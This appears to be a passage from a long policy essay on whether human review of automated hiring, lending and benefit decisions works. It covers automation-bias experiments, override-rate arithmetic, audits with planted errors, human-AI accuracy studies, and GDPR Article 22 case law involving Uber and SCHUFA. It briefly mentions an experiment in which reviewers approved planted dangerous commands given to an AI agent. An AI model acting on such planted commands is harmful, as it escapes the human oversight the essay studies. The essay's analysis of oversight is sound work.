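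The team used these results to train two versions of a system that recommended whom to hire or lend to. The "generic" version used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" version used neither. In the summer of 2023, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The researchers randomly assigned 460 of them to work without a recommendation, 474 to see the fair system's and 477 to see the generic system's. They told the last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate. They paid each participant according to how well one of the applicants that participant chose had worked or repaid.

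The professionals were as likely to follow the generic system as the fair one. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), the full report on the experiment, found that the generic system biased choices against women and Italians. The fair system reduced bias by gender but not by nationality, because people also overrode it to suit their own preferences. Before making any choices, 60% had said they preferred German applicants. People acted on their preferences about as much with the software as without it.

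In an earlier account, the EU Policy Lab (2024), the unit that ran the study, reported that the reviewers largely ignored the AI's advice, so they were not rubber-stamping it. The generic system still influenced their choices. The experiment therefore supports Green's first claim in a less familiar way. The reviewers were willing to disagree with the AI, but they did not disagree more with the system that discriminated, as reviewers are supposed to do.

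Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest a possible reason. They generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own sense of fairness when the two conflicted, and they asked for clearer guidance on when to override. Like many employers, the experiment also rewarded participants for choosing productive applicants rather than for choosing fairly. However, participants could not interview anyone or ask for more documents, and they judged applicants on the same six characteristics that the generic system used. The result is therefore strong evidence about quick choices from a short profile, but weaker evidence about the decisions of a loan officer who can telephone the applicant.

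Anthropic's newer experiment with planted commands shows deference more clearly, and its testers did worse as a session went on, which fits the argument about volume. But those commands were easy to recognise as dangerous, while bias in a hiring system may not show in any single choice. A reviewer who sees one pair of applicants can't tell whether the system would have preferred the woman if she had been a man.

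Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend that organisations audit the combined results of software and reviewers. An auditor who looks at a thousand decisions together can find patterns that a reviewer who sees them one at a time could not.

### Why a low override rate proves little

Regulators would find enforcement much easier if one number separated real review from token review, but a low override rate doesn't, because both a careful reviewer of good software and a passive reviewer of bad software would rarely override it. Still, Green found guidance in which the EU's data protection authorities and the UK's Information Commissioner warn that decisions may count as solely automated if people agree with the software too often.

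Suppose three lenders each process 1,000 applications, and at each of them the clerk changes 20 recommendations.

| Lender | Wrong recommendations | Wrong ones changed | Right ones changed | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good software, careful clerk | 20 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 4 |
| Poor software, passive clerk | 200 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 184 |
| Mediocre software, clerk changes every fiftieth file | 100 | 2 | 18 | 2% | 116 |

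All three lenders have an override rate of 2%. Review removes most of the errors at the first lender but fewer than one in ten at the second. At the third, review adds errors, because the clerk changes decisions without regard to their merits and most of those she changes were right. If a regulator set a minimum override rate of 2%, a lender would end up with clerks who review this way.

Let *e* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the clerk catches, and *w* the share of right recommendations that she wrongly changes. The override rate is then *ec* + (1 − *e*)*w*. A regulator who knows only this rate cannot work out *e*, *c* and *w* from it.

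An inspector can measure *c* and *w* directly by planting files whose right answer she already knows. Suppose she slips 50 wrong recommendations and 50 right ones into a clerk's normal work and keeps the planted decisions from reaching customers. The careful clerk in the table should catch about 45 of the 50 errors, the passive clerk four or five, and the clerk who changes every fiftieth file about one. Fifty errors are enough to tell these three apart but not to rank clerks finely, because a clerk who catches 10 of them could have a true rate from about 11% to 33%.

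Anthropic's experiment was a test of this kind. Its users' high approval rate could have meant that the agent was nearly always right, and only the planted commands showed how little protection such approvals can give.

The test may overstate a clerk's usual care, because a clerk who knows about planted files may look harder, especially if an inspector has announced a visit. An employer can make use of this effect by planting errors continuously. If 20 of a clerk's 1,000 files contain real errors and her employer adds 50 more with planted ones, the share of files with something to find rises from 2% to nearly 7%. This partly addresses the boredom that Hendrycks expects when reviewers find nothing for months. But the planted errors have to resemble real ones, because a clerk who learns to spot a misplaced decimal point may still miss an applicant whom the software has confused with someone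 else.

An inspector cannot easily show that software led a reviewer to the wrong decision when there is no agreed right answer. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that human oversight under the Act covers fundamental rights as well as accuracy, and that people disagree about what a fair hiring decision is. The article concludes that, for now, expert testimony is the only practical way to prove automation bias. Testing reviewers with planted errors can strengthen that testimony where the facts are clear, such as a misread income. These tests cannot settle a dispute over fairness, which requires auditors to examine the pattern across many decisions.

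Within those limits, the test could strengthen the weakest part of the case for a common minimum. In the earlier example, inspectors had to catch just over 8% of token reviewers for the fine to deter them. If inspectors tested one firm in ten without warning, and exposed nine in ten of the token reviewers tested, they would catch 9%.

### Evidence before approval

Green would demand the proof before an agency uses the software, in a report justifying its plan. He would rule out some uses however accurate the software is, and mentions facial recognition and predictive policing as candidates. For other uses, the agency would consider how much human discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy tests have shown the software to be. People should decide alone if the decision needs much discretion and the software is poor. The software could decide mostly or entirely by itself if it is good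 and the decision needs little discretion.

If the agency wants to combine the two, it would have to start from the assumption that human oversight does not work, and prove by experiment that people can oversee this software in this setting. Researchers would begin with ordinary volunteers, who are cheap and quick to recruit, and then test the officials who will do the job. The agency would then publish the report and get approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already does something similar for surveillance technology. Since 2018 its departments have had to explain each proposed use to the City Council, which discusses it at a public meeting and votes.

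Green wrote mainly about government, although he notes that much of his analysis applies elsewhere. His rule could still set a common minimum for competing lenders, because they would all have to meet the same standard of proof, but it would no longer guarantee a human reviewer for every decision. The cost of the experiments would also burden small lenders more than large ones. A lender that replaces its model every few months would need to repeat the tests or show that the old results still apply. Green asks agencies to keep monitoring how staff use the software, which would reduce this problem but not remove it.

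Lawmakers have begun to adopt parts of the criticism. The Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and members of the House of Lords, published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026, drawing on more than 70 written submissions and ten sessions of oral evidence. In a passage that Crick quotes, the committee wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" to make involvement meaningful. It wanted reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view not simply shaped by the software.

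The committee's wider proposals are close to Green's. Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI*, explains that systems with a high risk of harming human rights would need approval before anyone supplied or used them. Every firm in the supply chain would have to take care to prevent harm, and an independent regulator could take systems off the market. The committee also complained that large developers can pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems, and that these organisations are often less powerful and less able to spot the risks. Elish describes a similar transfer of blame from an organisation to its employee.

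The government had two months to reply. Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government made no commitments by the deadline, so the committee's view of human review remains a recommendation.

Huq argues that English judges could ask for some of this evidence without a new law. In the *Tameside* case of 1976, a minister had ordered a council to go ahead with a school reorganisation without finding out whether the council's own plan was workable. The case established that public officials must take reasonable steps to inform themselves before they decide. Huq would extend this duty to officials who rely substantially on AI, who would have to check whether the system is suitable and reliable as well as look into the facts of each case. The standard is low, since judges step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought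 it knew enough. The duty also applies only to public bodies, so a private lender would not breach it by failing to test its scoring software or the clerk who approves the scores.

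## The case for regulating outcomes instead of requiring a reviewer

Green would let good software decide almost alone when little discretion is needed. Some legal scholars and business groups would go further and generally stop requiring reviewers. They want the law to set standards for accuracy, fairness, explanation and redress, and to let each organisation choose how to meet them. A lender would not have to keep clerks who added mistakes, but could keep those who helped it meet the standards.

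### Huq's search for a justification

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Aziz Huq (2020) looks for a principle that would entitle everyone to a human decision from the state, and finds none. He starts with accuracy. American courts ask whether a procedure keeps errors low enough across all cases, without guaranteeing any individual a correct decision. By that measure, software often beats people at tasks both can do. Huq cites a study of domestic violence cases in which moving release decisions from judges to software could have cut the share of repeat offenders among released defendants from 20% to 10%.

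A preference for human decisions can also do harm outside the courts. In 2018 the city of Flint, Michigan, gave in to community pressure and stopped using a highly effective program that predicted which water pipes were defective. When people chose the pipes instead, they found far fewer defective ones.

Software can treat groups unequally, but Huq doubts that a human reviewer fixes this. Studies of bail software show that it cannot equalise every common measure of false alarms across groups at once, and human judges can make more errors and distribute them just as unequally. Other critics object that software decisions come without reasons. In The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision*, Cary Coglianese repeats Huq's answer that officials often give no reasons either, as when police stop someone in the street or the Supreme Court declines to hear a case.

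Huq accepts that software can concentrate power in governments and large companies, but he doubts that individuals can regain any of that power by demanding reviews one at a time. He suggests frequent audits as a steadier safeguard against automation bias.

He tentatively proposes a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead of a right to a human decision. At a minimum, the software must not rely on flawed training data and must meet common industry standards of performance. He leaves open how to judge whether it respects privacy and equality. He also excludes decisions where the state has too little historical data, has nothing measurable to predict, or must settle an ethical question. His argument therefore applies much better to forecasting loan repayments than to judging whether a dismissal is fair.

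Coglianese says governments should test and validate their systems before use and audit them repeatedly afterwards. He adds that people do not always want a human involved. For example, eBay uses an automated tool to settle disputes between buyers and sellers, and customers who have used it are apparently more likely to return than those who never had a dispute.

Some critics of the right do not want to hand more decisions to software. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that the European version has failed to serve any of the purposes its defenders give for it, from accuracy to dignity. He still wants to strengthen human agency, but through other legal mechanisms.

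### The argument from legal certainty

Businesses and governments usually make a narrower case. Some firms did not rely on the GDPR's exemption for decisions necessary for a contract because a person could have made the same decision, so automation did not seem necessary. The European Commission's *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025), which accompanied the proposal to loosen Article 22, gives this as a reason for the change. The Commission wanted firms to know when they could lawfully automate. It also expected lower compliance costs and more innovation, but admitted that it could not support these gains "with precise figures".

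The Commission would have kept the right to obtain human review after an automated decision. EDRi replied that human intervention could still become a formality.

Barczentewicz (2026), in *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee*, calls the point about necessity the Commission's most useful clarification of Article 22, and regrets that national governments want to move it out of the binding text. Svenskt Näringsliv (the Confederation of Swedish Enterprise), in *Rådet backar från förenkling av GDPR-regler* (2026), complains more generally that these governments have abandoned simplification and competitiveness. Britain's 2025 reform shows similar priorities. Barczentewicz notes that its data protection regulator must now weigh privacy against innovation, competition and crime prevention.

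These arguments are about cost and certainty, not about whether software decides well. The outcome approach also requires both permission to automate and a standard that automated decisions must meet, and the Commission's change to Article 22 did not add such a standard.

### Do people improve the software's decisions?

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores vary). But they did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better.

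When the AI alone did better than people alone, a person and an AI working together scored 0.54 below the AI, but when people did better, the pair scored 0.46 above the people. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer, which is close to what many human-review mandates require.

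In *AutoAnalysis*, the same team repeated the analysis for generative AI, using 420 papers, nearly all of them new (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026). Pairs of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 comparisons, because most experiments never tested the AI alone. Pairs did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this may reflect other features of those experiments.

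Recent experiments show why a person often adds little. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) asked more than 420 people and GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, questions about knowledge, long documents and deception. The model answered 68.9% correctly. Choosing between the model's answer and the people's based on confidence raised accuracy only to 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of questions, but the model's confidence did little to identify those questions. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) found that people trying to detect lies were only 76% accurate when they saw the judgments of a system that was 90% accurate.

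Results in medicine are mixed. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which doctors with a language model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and doctors without one scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the unaided doctors. *From Tool to Teammate* reports better results from a system that compared a clinician's diagnosis with its own and commented on the differences. The clinicians improved by seven to ten points, though the AI alone still scored highest.

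In other experiments, people working with an AI scored higher than the AI alone. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, asked 66 law students to check debt cases that defendants had not contested. Those who worked with an AI system that quoted the relevant lines of each file scored slightly above the AI alone on six of seven legal requirements and caught most of its mistakes, but the advantage was not statistically significant.

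| Task | Source | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | Vaccaro and colleagues | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | Vaccaro and colleagues | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Diagnosing patients in test cases | *From Tool to Teammate* | 75% | 90% | 82–85% |
| Checking the last payment date and time limit in debt cases | Worledge and colleagues | 78% | 87% | 88% |
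| Questions on which the AI was least confident | Xu and colleagues | 28.4% | 37.7% | 38.3% |

The advantage was larger in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), an experiment with question-answering teams. The teams answered 81.7% of questions correctly, while even the best AI on each team, chosen separately for each question, would have got about 75%.

Researchers still disagree about which models do better with a human partner. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) found that people with GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, did better than GPT-4o alone, but *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (2026) lists it among the models that do better alone. The second paper argues that accuracy alone cannot determine whether a person will help, because she helps most when she has evidence that the AI lacks. If both have read the same file and she treats the AI's answer as independent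 confirmation, she counts the same evidence twice. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* also attributes the success of mixed groups to people and AI making different mistakes. But those results came from combining several opinions, whereas most mandates give one person the power to overrule the AI.

None of these tasks is a real loan decision, and the models named in the experiments are weaker than the best available at the end of 2026. If the 2024 pattern still holds, reviewers will reduce accuracy in a growing share of tasks as software becomes more accurate than the people who check it.

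### When a reviewer adds more errors than she removes

Suppose software decides 1,000 cases and gets 20 wrong. A clerk reviews every decision and corrects five of the errors, but she also wrongly reverses 1% of the 980 correct decisions, which adds nearly ten. The total number of errors rises from 20 to about 25.

To break even, she would have to catch 49% of the errors. In the notation used earlier, review reduces errors only if *ec* is greater than (1 − *e*)*w*. The catch rate she needs depends heavily on how good the software is:

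| Software's error rate | Errors in 1,000 cases | Errors she adds by reversing 1% of correct decisions | Catch rate needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 9 | 9% |
| 5% | 50 | 9.5 | 19% |
| 2% | 20 | 9.8 | 49% |
| 1% | 10 | 9.9 | 99% |
| 0.5% | 5 | 9.95 | Impossible |

The same clerk reduces errors when the software is poor but adds them when it is very good. The clerk's own accuracy matters just as much. In the earlier comparison of three lenders, the careful clerk cut the errors from 20 to four. Lawmakers can't tell whether requiring review will reduce errors unless they know the error rates of both the software and the reviewer.

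Supporters of outcome standards would let a firm use its clerk more selectively. Suppose the software flags 100 doubtful cases that contain 15 of its 20 errors. If the clerk reviews only those, she removes about four errors and adds fewer than one, so the total falls to about 17. A law that requires her to read every file rules this out. But selective review works only if the software can identify the cases it is likely to get wrong, and the model that Xu and colleagues tested largely could not.

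### What an outcome rule would do to the race

An outcome rule can also set a common minimum, because it can hold every competitor to the same results. Suppose each error is a wrongful refusal that costs the applicant €2,000, and the law makes the lender pay that amount in full. The careful clerk prevents 16 errors in 1,000 files, which saves the lender €32,000, and she costs €8,000 at 12 minutes a file and €40 an hour. A rival that dismissed a similar clerk would lose more in compensation than it saved in wages, so the race to full autonomy would stop at lenders with such clerks. It would continue at lenders whose clerks add errors, and applicants would be better off.

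Now suppose only one in ten of the wrongly refused applicants finds out and claims compensation. The careful clerk then saves the lender €3,200, so the lender dismisses her even though she prevents €32,000 of harm. An enforced mandate would have kept her in the job. Compensation ten times as high would restore the lender's incentive to keep her, if courts were willing to award it. Outcome rules therefore depend on detection as much as mandates do.

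### Measuring the outcome

Regulators could check for errors directly, but they would need to know the right answers. Worledge and colleagues audited 188 debt cases that a Los Angeles court had decided in favour of companies that buy old debts. Three trained law students read each case, taking about 14 minutes per reading. They found that 4% of the claims should have failed outright and that 10% of the judgments were for too much money. The court had rejected none of the 92 requests in a random sample, although six had defects serious enough for rejection.

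That audit took roughly 130 hours of reading and covered written legal requirements on which trained readers mostly agreed. Estimating a 2% error rate to within half a percentage point would require reading about 3,000 cases, which would take about 2,100 hours at the same pace. A large bank could afford this, but a small lender might find it more expensive than paying a clerk to review decisions.

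A regulator cannot enforce an accuracy standard when the right answer is unknown, and for many decisions no amount of reading would reveal it. A lender rarely learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. Huq himself reports the objections that nobody has a good measure of a defendant's propensity for violence or of a teacher's contribution to pupils' learning.

It is easier to find out whether a reviewer helps, because an auditor only has to check the decisions she changed, which in the worked example are about 15 in 1,000. If he can establish the right answer in those cases, he will learn whether she removes more errors than she adds, but not how many errors remain in the cases she left alone.

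### What average accuracy leaves out

Two systems with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm. In the worked example, the clerk removes five errors and adds nearly ten. If the errors she catches are on average at least twice as serious as those she adds, her review is worthwhile even though the total number of errors rises. For instance, she might stop the software from cutting off a disabled person's income but wrongly delay some minor payments herself.

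Errors also do more harm when they fall on the same people. Suppose a million applicants would all repay a loan, but three lenders use the same software, which wrongly refuses the same 2% of them. Those 20,000 people cannot borrow from any of the three. If each lender adds a clerk as inaccurate as the one in the worked example, each lender's wrongful refusals rise to 24,800, but the number of people refused by all three falls to about 8,400, because an applicant needs only one clerk to notice the mistake. This assumes that the clerks err independently, and clerks who share a prejudice would help less. A regulator could get some of the same benefit by requiring lenders to use different software.

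People may also value review for reasons other than preventing errors. Solove and Matsumi (2023), in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*, argue that poor human decision-making does not justify replacing people with machines, because decisions about human beings raise special emotional and moral considerations. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, argue for an individual right to challenge AI decisions, modelled on due process, alongside regulation of the systems themselves.

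Huq retells a case that shows what a right to human review could do. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, lost a chance of federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her. She needed someone to look into her case, as one conscientious employee did, because a low average error rate would not have helped her.

According to Coglianese, Huq answers the dignity argument by saying that an encounter with a hurried official can be humiliating too. The official may air a claimant's failings or dislike her, while a machine does neither. This is a fair objection to many welfare offices, but it is as much a reason to improve hearings as to hold fewer of them.

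A human decision also gives people someone who must answer for it, but a reviewer's signature does not guarantee that accountability. AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving without Reasoners* (2025) describes Nevada's plan to have software draft unemployment benefit rulings from hearing transcripts and evidence. A human referee would sign or revise each ruling, and the state hoped to cut the time from three hours to five minutes. In five minutes, a referee can hardly weigh what a claimant said at a hearing.

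### The disagreement that numbers would not settle

Even if they agreed on the facts, advocates of outcome standards and defenders of human review would disagree about whether a human decision is only a means to good results or something the decision-maker owes to the person affected. Suppose both accept that review raises errors from 20 to 25 in every 1,000 cases, that the errors are equally serious, and that nobody can find a better reviewer. The advocate would object that five more people are wronged for the sake of a procedure. The defender may think the extra errors are acceptable because all 1,000 people had someone able to hear them and obliged to answer to them.

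They would also disagree about who should decide. Software may correctly predict that a man recovering from an illness is likely to miss payments, but someone still has to choose whether the lender should refuse him, give him more time or charge him more. They can make that choice once for everyone when designing the system, or case by case after considering each applicant's circumstances. Huq accepts that a human decision-maker can keep the law open to revision, but thinks other institutions could do the same. His opponents want that discretion to rest with someone close to the person affected.

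Letting each applicant choose between an automated decision and a human one could settle part of the dispute. Applicants who value a hearing could then accept the higher risk of human error for themselves. But a lender that designs the software and sets the terms of the choice would still hold most of the power, even if every applicant were content with the decision.

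## Which decisions the European ban covers: Article 22 of the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR already gives people a limited choice over whether software alone makes important decisions about them. A company may let software decide alone if the customer explicitly consents or another exception applies. Otherwise, a person must have a real say in the result. The article binds lenders, employers and online platforms, so it could serve as a common minimum standard across much of the economy. But companies have found several ways to argue that their decisions fall outside it.

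### The conditions and the exceptions

The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016) gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects on them or "similarly significantly affects" them. The ban therefore applies only if there is a decision, software made it without meaningful human involvement, and its effects are serious.

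Decisions about loans and jobs are usually serious enough for the ban to cover. The Article 29 Working Party's *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017), which the EU's national data protection authorities jointly wrote and revised in February 2018, count the loss of a contract, a welfare benefit or citizenship as a legal effect. Refusing someone credit, work, health care or a university place can be just as serious. An advertisement for clothes normally is not, but repeated advertisements for expensive loans may be if they target people already in financial trouble. A company that places millions of advertisements a day may not know in advance which of them the ban covers.

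Unlike the EU's 1995 rule, the ban can cover a decision even if the software has built no profile of the person. The guidelines give the example of a speeding fine based only on camera evidence.

The exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent matter more in practice than the conditions. A law can authorise automated checks for fraud and tax evasion, for example, but a company that suspects a customer of fraud cannot use the legal authorisation exception without such a law.

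The Article 29 Working Party advised that automation is not "necessary" if a less intrusive method would work as well. It also gave an example that favours large companies, in which an employer that receives tens of thousands of applications for one job may need software to reject the irrelevant ones because reading them all is impractical.

Suppose a recruiter needs five minutes to review each application. An employer with 200 applications needs about 17 hours of reading, while one with 20,000 needs almost 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of one person's work. On the regulators' reasoning, the second employer has a good claim to the exception and the first has almost none. An employer can also strengthen its claim by letting people apply with a single click, which brings in more applications. The exception is sensible for any one employer, but it weakens the minimum standard that all employers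 share, because the firms with the most to gain from dropping review are the most likely to qualify.

A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must still let people obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. In effect, these exceptions turn the ban into a right to human review on request. At the rates used earlier, a lender pays €8,000 to review 1,000 applications, but only €160 if it qualifies for an exception and just 20 applicants ask for review. This gives competing lenders a strong reason to qualify.

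The limits are tighter for sensitive data, such as information about health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions or trade union membership. To base an automated decision on such data, a company needs one of the ordinary exceptions, plus either explicit consent to the use of the data or a law that serves a substantial public interest. A life insurer might show that automation is necessary for its contracts, but it would still need each customer's explicit consent before its software could base a decision on her medical history.

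### A ban, or a right to object?

Before the GDPR applied, lawyers and regulators disagreed about whether Article 22 bans anything at all. In October 2017 the regulators' draft guidelines called it a prohibition. Meyer, in *Did the WP29 misinterpret the GDPR on automated decision-making?*, interviewed two privacy lawyers who thought this was wrong. Eduardo Ustaran of Hogan Lovells pointed out that the article is in a chapter of rights that people can choose to exercise. Elsewhere the regulation uses explicit wording for prohibitions, such as that processing data about ethnic origin or political opinions "shall be prohibited". Elle Todd of CMS added that the British regulator also described Article 22 as a right.

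Ustaran was partly worried about the effect on businesses. If the article were a ban, online shops that charge customers different prices might need each customer's explicit consent, which he called very unrealistic.

The regulators kept their view in the final version. They argued that the GDPR's preamble lists the cases in which automated decisions "should be allowed", which implies that they are otherwise forbidden. They added that a ban protects people who don't know that software is judging them. The EU's highest court, the CJEU, settled the question in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It called Article 22 a "prohibition in principle" and held that a company can break it even if nobody invokes it.

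How much a company must spend on reviewers depends on whether Article 22 is a ban or only a right to object. If it were only a right to object, a lender could automate every decision and keep one clerk for the few customers who complained. Every lender could do the same, so the rule would do little to slow the race to full autonomy. Under a ban, a lender that doesn't qualify for an exception has to arrange for human review before it refuses anyone. Regulators can also act against the lender without first finding a customer who objected at the time.

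### Three ways round the word "solely"

A lender that qualifies for none of the exceptions can still try to escape the ban by arguing that its decisions are not *solely* automated. It could employ a clerk to approve whatever the software decides. It could buy a credit score from another company and claim that the score is not a decision and that its own decision is not automated. Or it could call the software's output a recommendation that the clerk is free to reject, even though she rarely does.

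The Article 29 Working Party had anticipated that people might approve automated decisions in name only. It wrote that a company cannot avoid the ban by "fabricating human involvement", and that oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". It also said the reviewer should consider all relevant data.

Under the same guidelines, the ban does not apply if the software only makes a recommendation and a person weighs it with other factors before making the final decision. This exemption is reasonable but hard to check. A clerk could glance at a payslip for 20 seconds, agree with the software and truthfully say that she considered another factor. The regulators set no minimum time for a review and no limit on the number of files a person may review.

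The GDPR requires a company to assess the dangers in writing before it starts processing that is likely to put people at high risk. The guidelines say this assessment should record how much human involvement there is and at what stage. An inspector could compare this record with the company's computer logs. If the assessment describes careful review but the logs show approvals four seconds apart, the inspector has good evidence of token review.

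But the guidelines do not bind courts, so companies could reasonably wait to see whether judges would accept a purely nominal reviewer.

### Two reviewers at Uber

An Amsterdam court at first accepted such an arrangement. Uber had permanently closed the accounts of four drivers, three in the United Kingdom and one in Portugal, because it suspected them of fraud. The company said that its software only detected possible fraud, and that specialised staff then investigated and two of them had to agree before it closed an account. De Clercq's *Amsterdam District Court rules on automated decision making Uber*, a law firm's summary, explains that the judges relied on this account to find "meaningful human intervention" and reject the drivers' claim.

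On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion for three of the four drivers. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, another law firm's analysis, Uber had not explained how its staff influenced the decisions. The court also saw no evidence that Uber had contacted these drivers or let them give their side. Turner (2023) quotes the court's finding that the reviews were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". The fourth driver lost on this point because Uber had interviewed him before it closed his account, which made it plausible that a person had really intervened.

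The company told both courts that two trained employees had to agree. The first court accepted this description of the procedure as enough, while the second wanted to know what the employees had done in these particular cases. The second court's approach makes token review much easier to detect, because a driver cannot prove that the employees gave his case no thought, but the company can produce their notes if they did consider it.

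It also shows companies how they could protect a token review, by telephoning each driver for five minutes and then following the software anyway. Even so, a call is more useful than a second signature because it can give the reviewer facts that the software lacked. For example, a driver accused of taking a detour to inflate the fare can explain that the road was closed.

The drivers mainly won information. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court ruled on three linked cases, one of which concerned Ola, another ride-hailing company. It rejected the argument that trade secrets justified withholding the reasons for automated decisions. When Uber did not give two of the drivers the explanation they were owed, a court ordered it to pay them €584,000, plus €4,000 for each day of delay. ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000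 in penalties for failure to comply*, a statement from the drivers' union, makes clear that the penalty was for disobeying the disclosure order, not for the symbolic reviews.

The rulings covered much more than dismissals. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Netherlands Uber Ola found to violate drivers rights* lists assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers and estimating the probability of fraud among the decisions that met the legal test. A manager can review a dismissal before it takes effect, but nobody can review every fare before the passenger gets into the car. A company that automates fares therefore breaks the law unless it qualifies for an exception or changes how it sets prices.

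### When one company scores and another decides

In Germany, a lender refused a loan to a woman known in court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. SCHUFA is a private agency that predicts whether people will repay by comparing them with others who share certain characteristics. OQ asked SCHUFA for the data it had used and demanded that it delete entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but would not reveal which factors it had used or how it had weighted them. It added that its business partners made the actual decisions.

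If that defence had succeeded, SCHUFA and a bank could both have claimed that the ban did not apply to them, SCHUFA because it only calculated a number and the bank because its own employee made the decision. OQ could not have obtained a full explanation from either, since SCHUFA would have had no duty to give one and the bank did not know how SCHUFA had calculated her score.

The CJEU closed the gap on 7 December 2023, more than five years after OQ complained to the regulator in the state of Hesse. It held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The judges said a narrower reading would risk letting companies circumvent Article 22.

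Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* takes this to mean that the ban can apply even where bank staff are involved, if they nearly always follow the score. The judges did not use those words, but their reasoning supports this reading. They looked at how much the score affected the outcome, and a clerk who always follows the score does not reduce its effect.

The Court set no numerical threshold for when a bank draws strongly on a score. Suppose 100 people with poor scores apply for loans. A bank that refuses 98 of them plainly draws strongly on the score, while one whose clerks examine payslips and savings and lend to 40 probably does not. A bank might approve a few applicants with poor scores at random to look independent, like the clerk in the earlier comparison of lenders who changed every fiftieth file. It might instead combine the score with other data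 in its own software. The agency's score would then matter less, but the bank's own decision would be solely automated and would need an exception.

It is also uncertain how far the reasoning applies to a single company that keeps scoring and deciding as separate internal steps. The Court stressed that three parties were involved and that dividing the work between two of them could leave the person affected without protection. A bank that calculates its own scores already holds all the information, so the gap in protection is smaller. A judge could still apply the wider point that a score which determines the outcome is a decision, whoever calculates it.

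Many banks buy scores from the same agency, so a judgment that binds the agency affects all of them at once, and none can gain a competitive advantage by ignoring it. But the judgment does not guarantee applicants a human reviewer. SCHUFA could continue as before if a German law authorised its scoring with proper safeguards, including at least the right to human intervention and to challenge the decision. The referring court seriously doubted that the existing German law was good enough, because it regulated the use of scores but not their calculation.

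### The fine on Uber

Neither the Amsterdam rulings nor the SCHUFA judgment cost anyone much money, but on 21 August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority announced that it had fined Uber €824,990,000. It was the second-largest fine imposed under the GDPR, after the €1.2 billion that Ireland imposed on Meta in 2023 for sending Europeans' data to the United States.

The case began when 171 French drivers complained to the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights organisation. It filed a collective complaint with the French regulator, CNIL, in 2020 and added to it in 2021, according to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026). The Dutch authority took over the investigation because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. It had already fined Uber twice over the same drivers' complaints, €10 million in 2023 for giving poor information and €290 million in 2024 for sending drivers' data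 to the United States.

The new fine concerned events between 2018 and 2022. The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* explains that Uber's systems temporarily closed drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed them permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while their accounts were closed. The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these automated decisions. It said the company had since ended the violations.

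Uber disputes the central finding. According to Sterling's Reuters report, *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, the company said its policies included human reviews and let drivers challenge a suspension. It said suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it had never automated permanent deactivations. It also called the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivations for low ratings in Europe in 2021.

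| Type of deactivation | What the Dutch authority found | Uber's position |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary, for suspected fraud | No human involvement | Usually brief, and drivers could dispute it |
| Temporary, for low ratings | No human involvement | Its policies include human review and a chance to dispute |
| Permanent, for low ratings | No human involvement in some cases | It never automated permanent deactivations |
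| Permanent, for suspected fraud | Not among the violations that the French regulator lists | A person reviewed each one |

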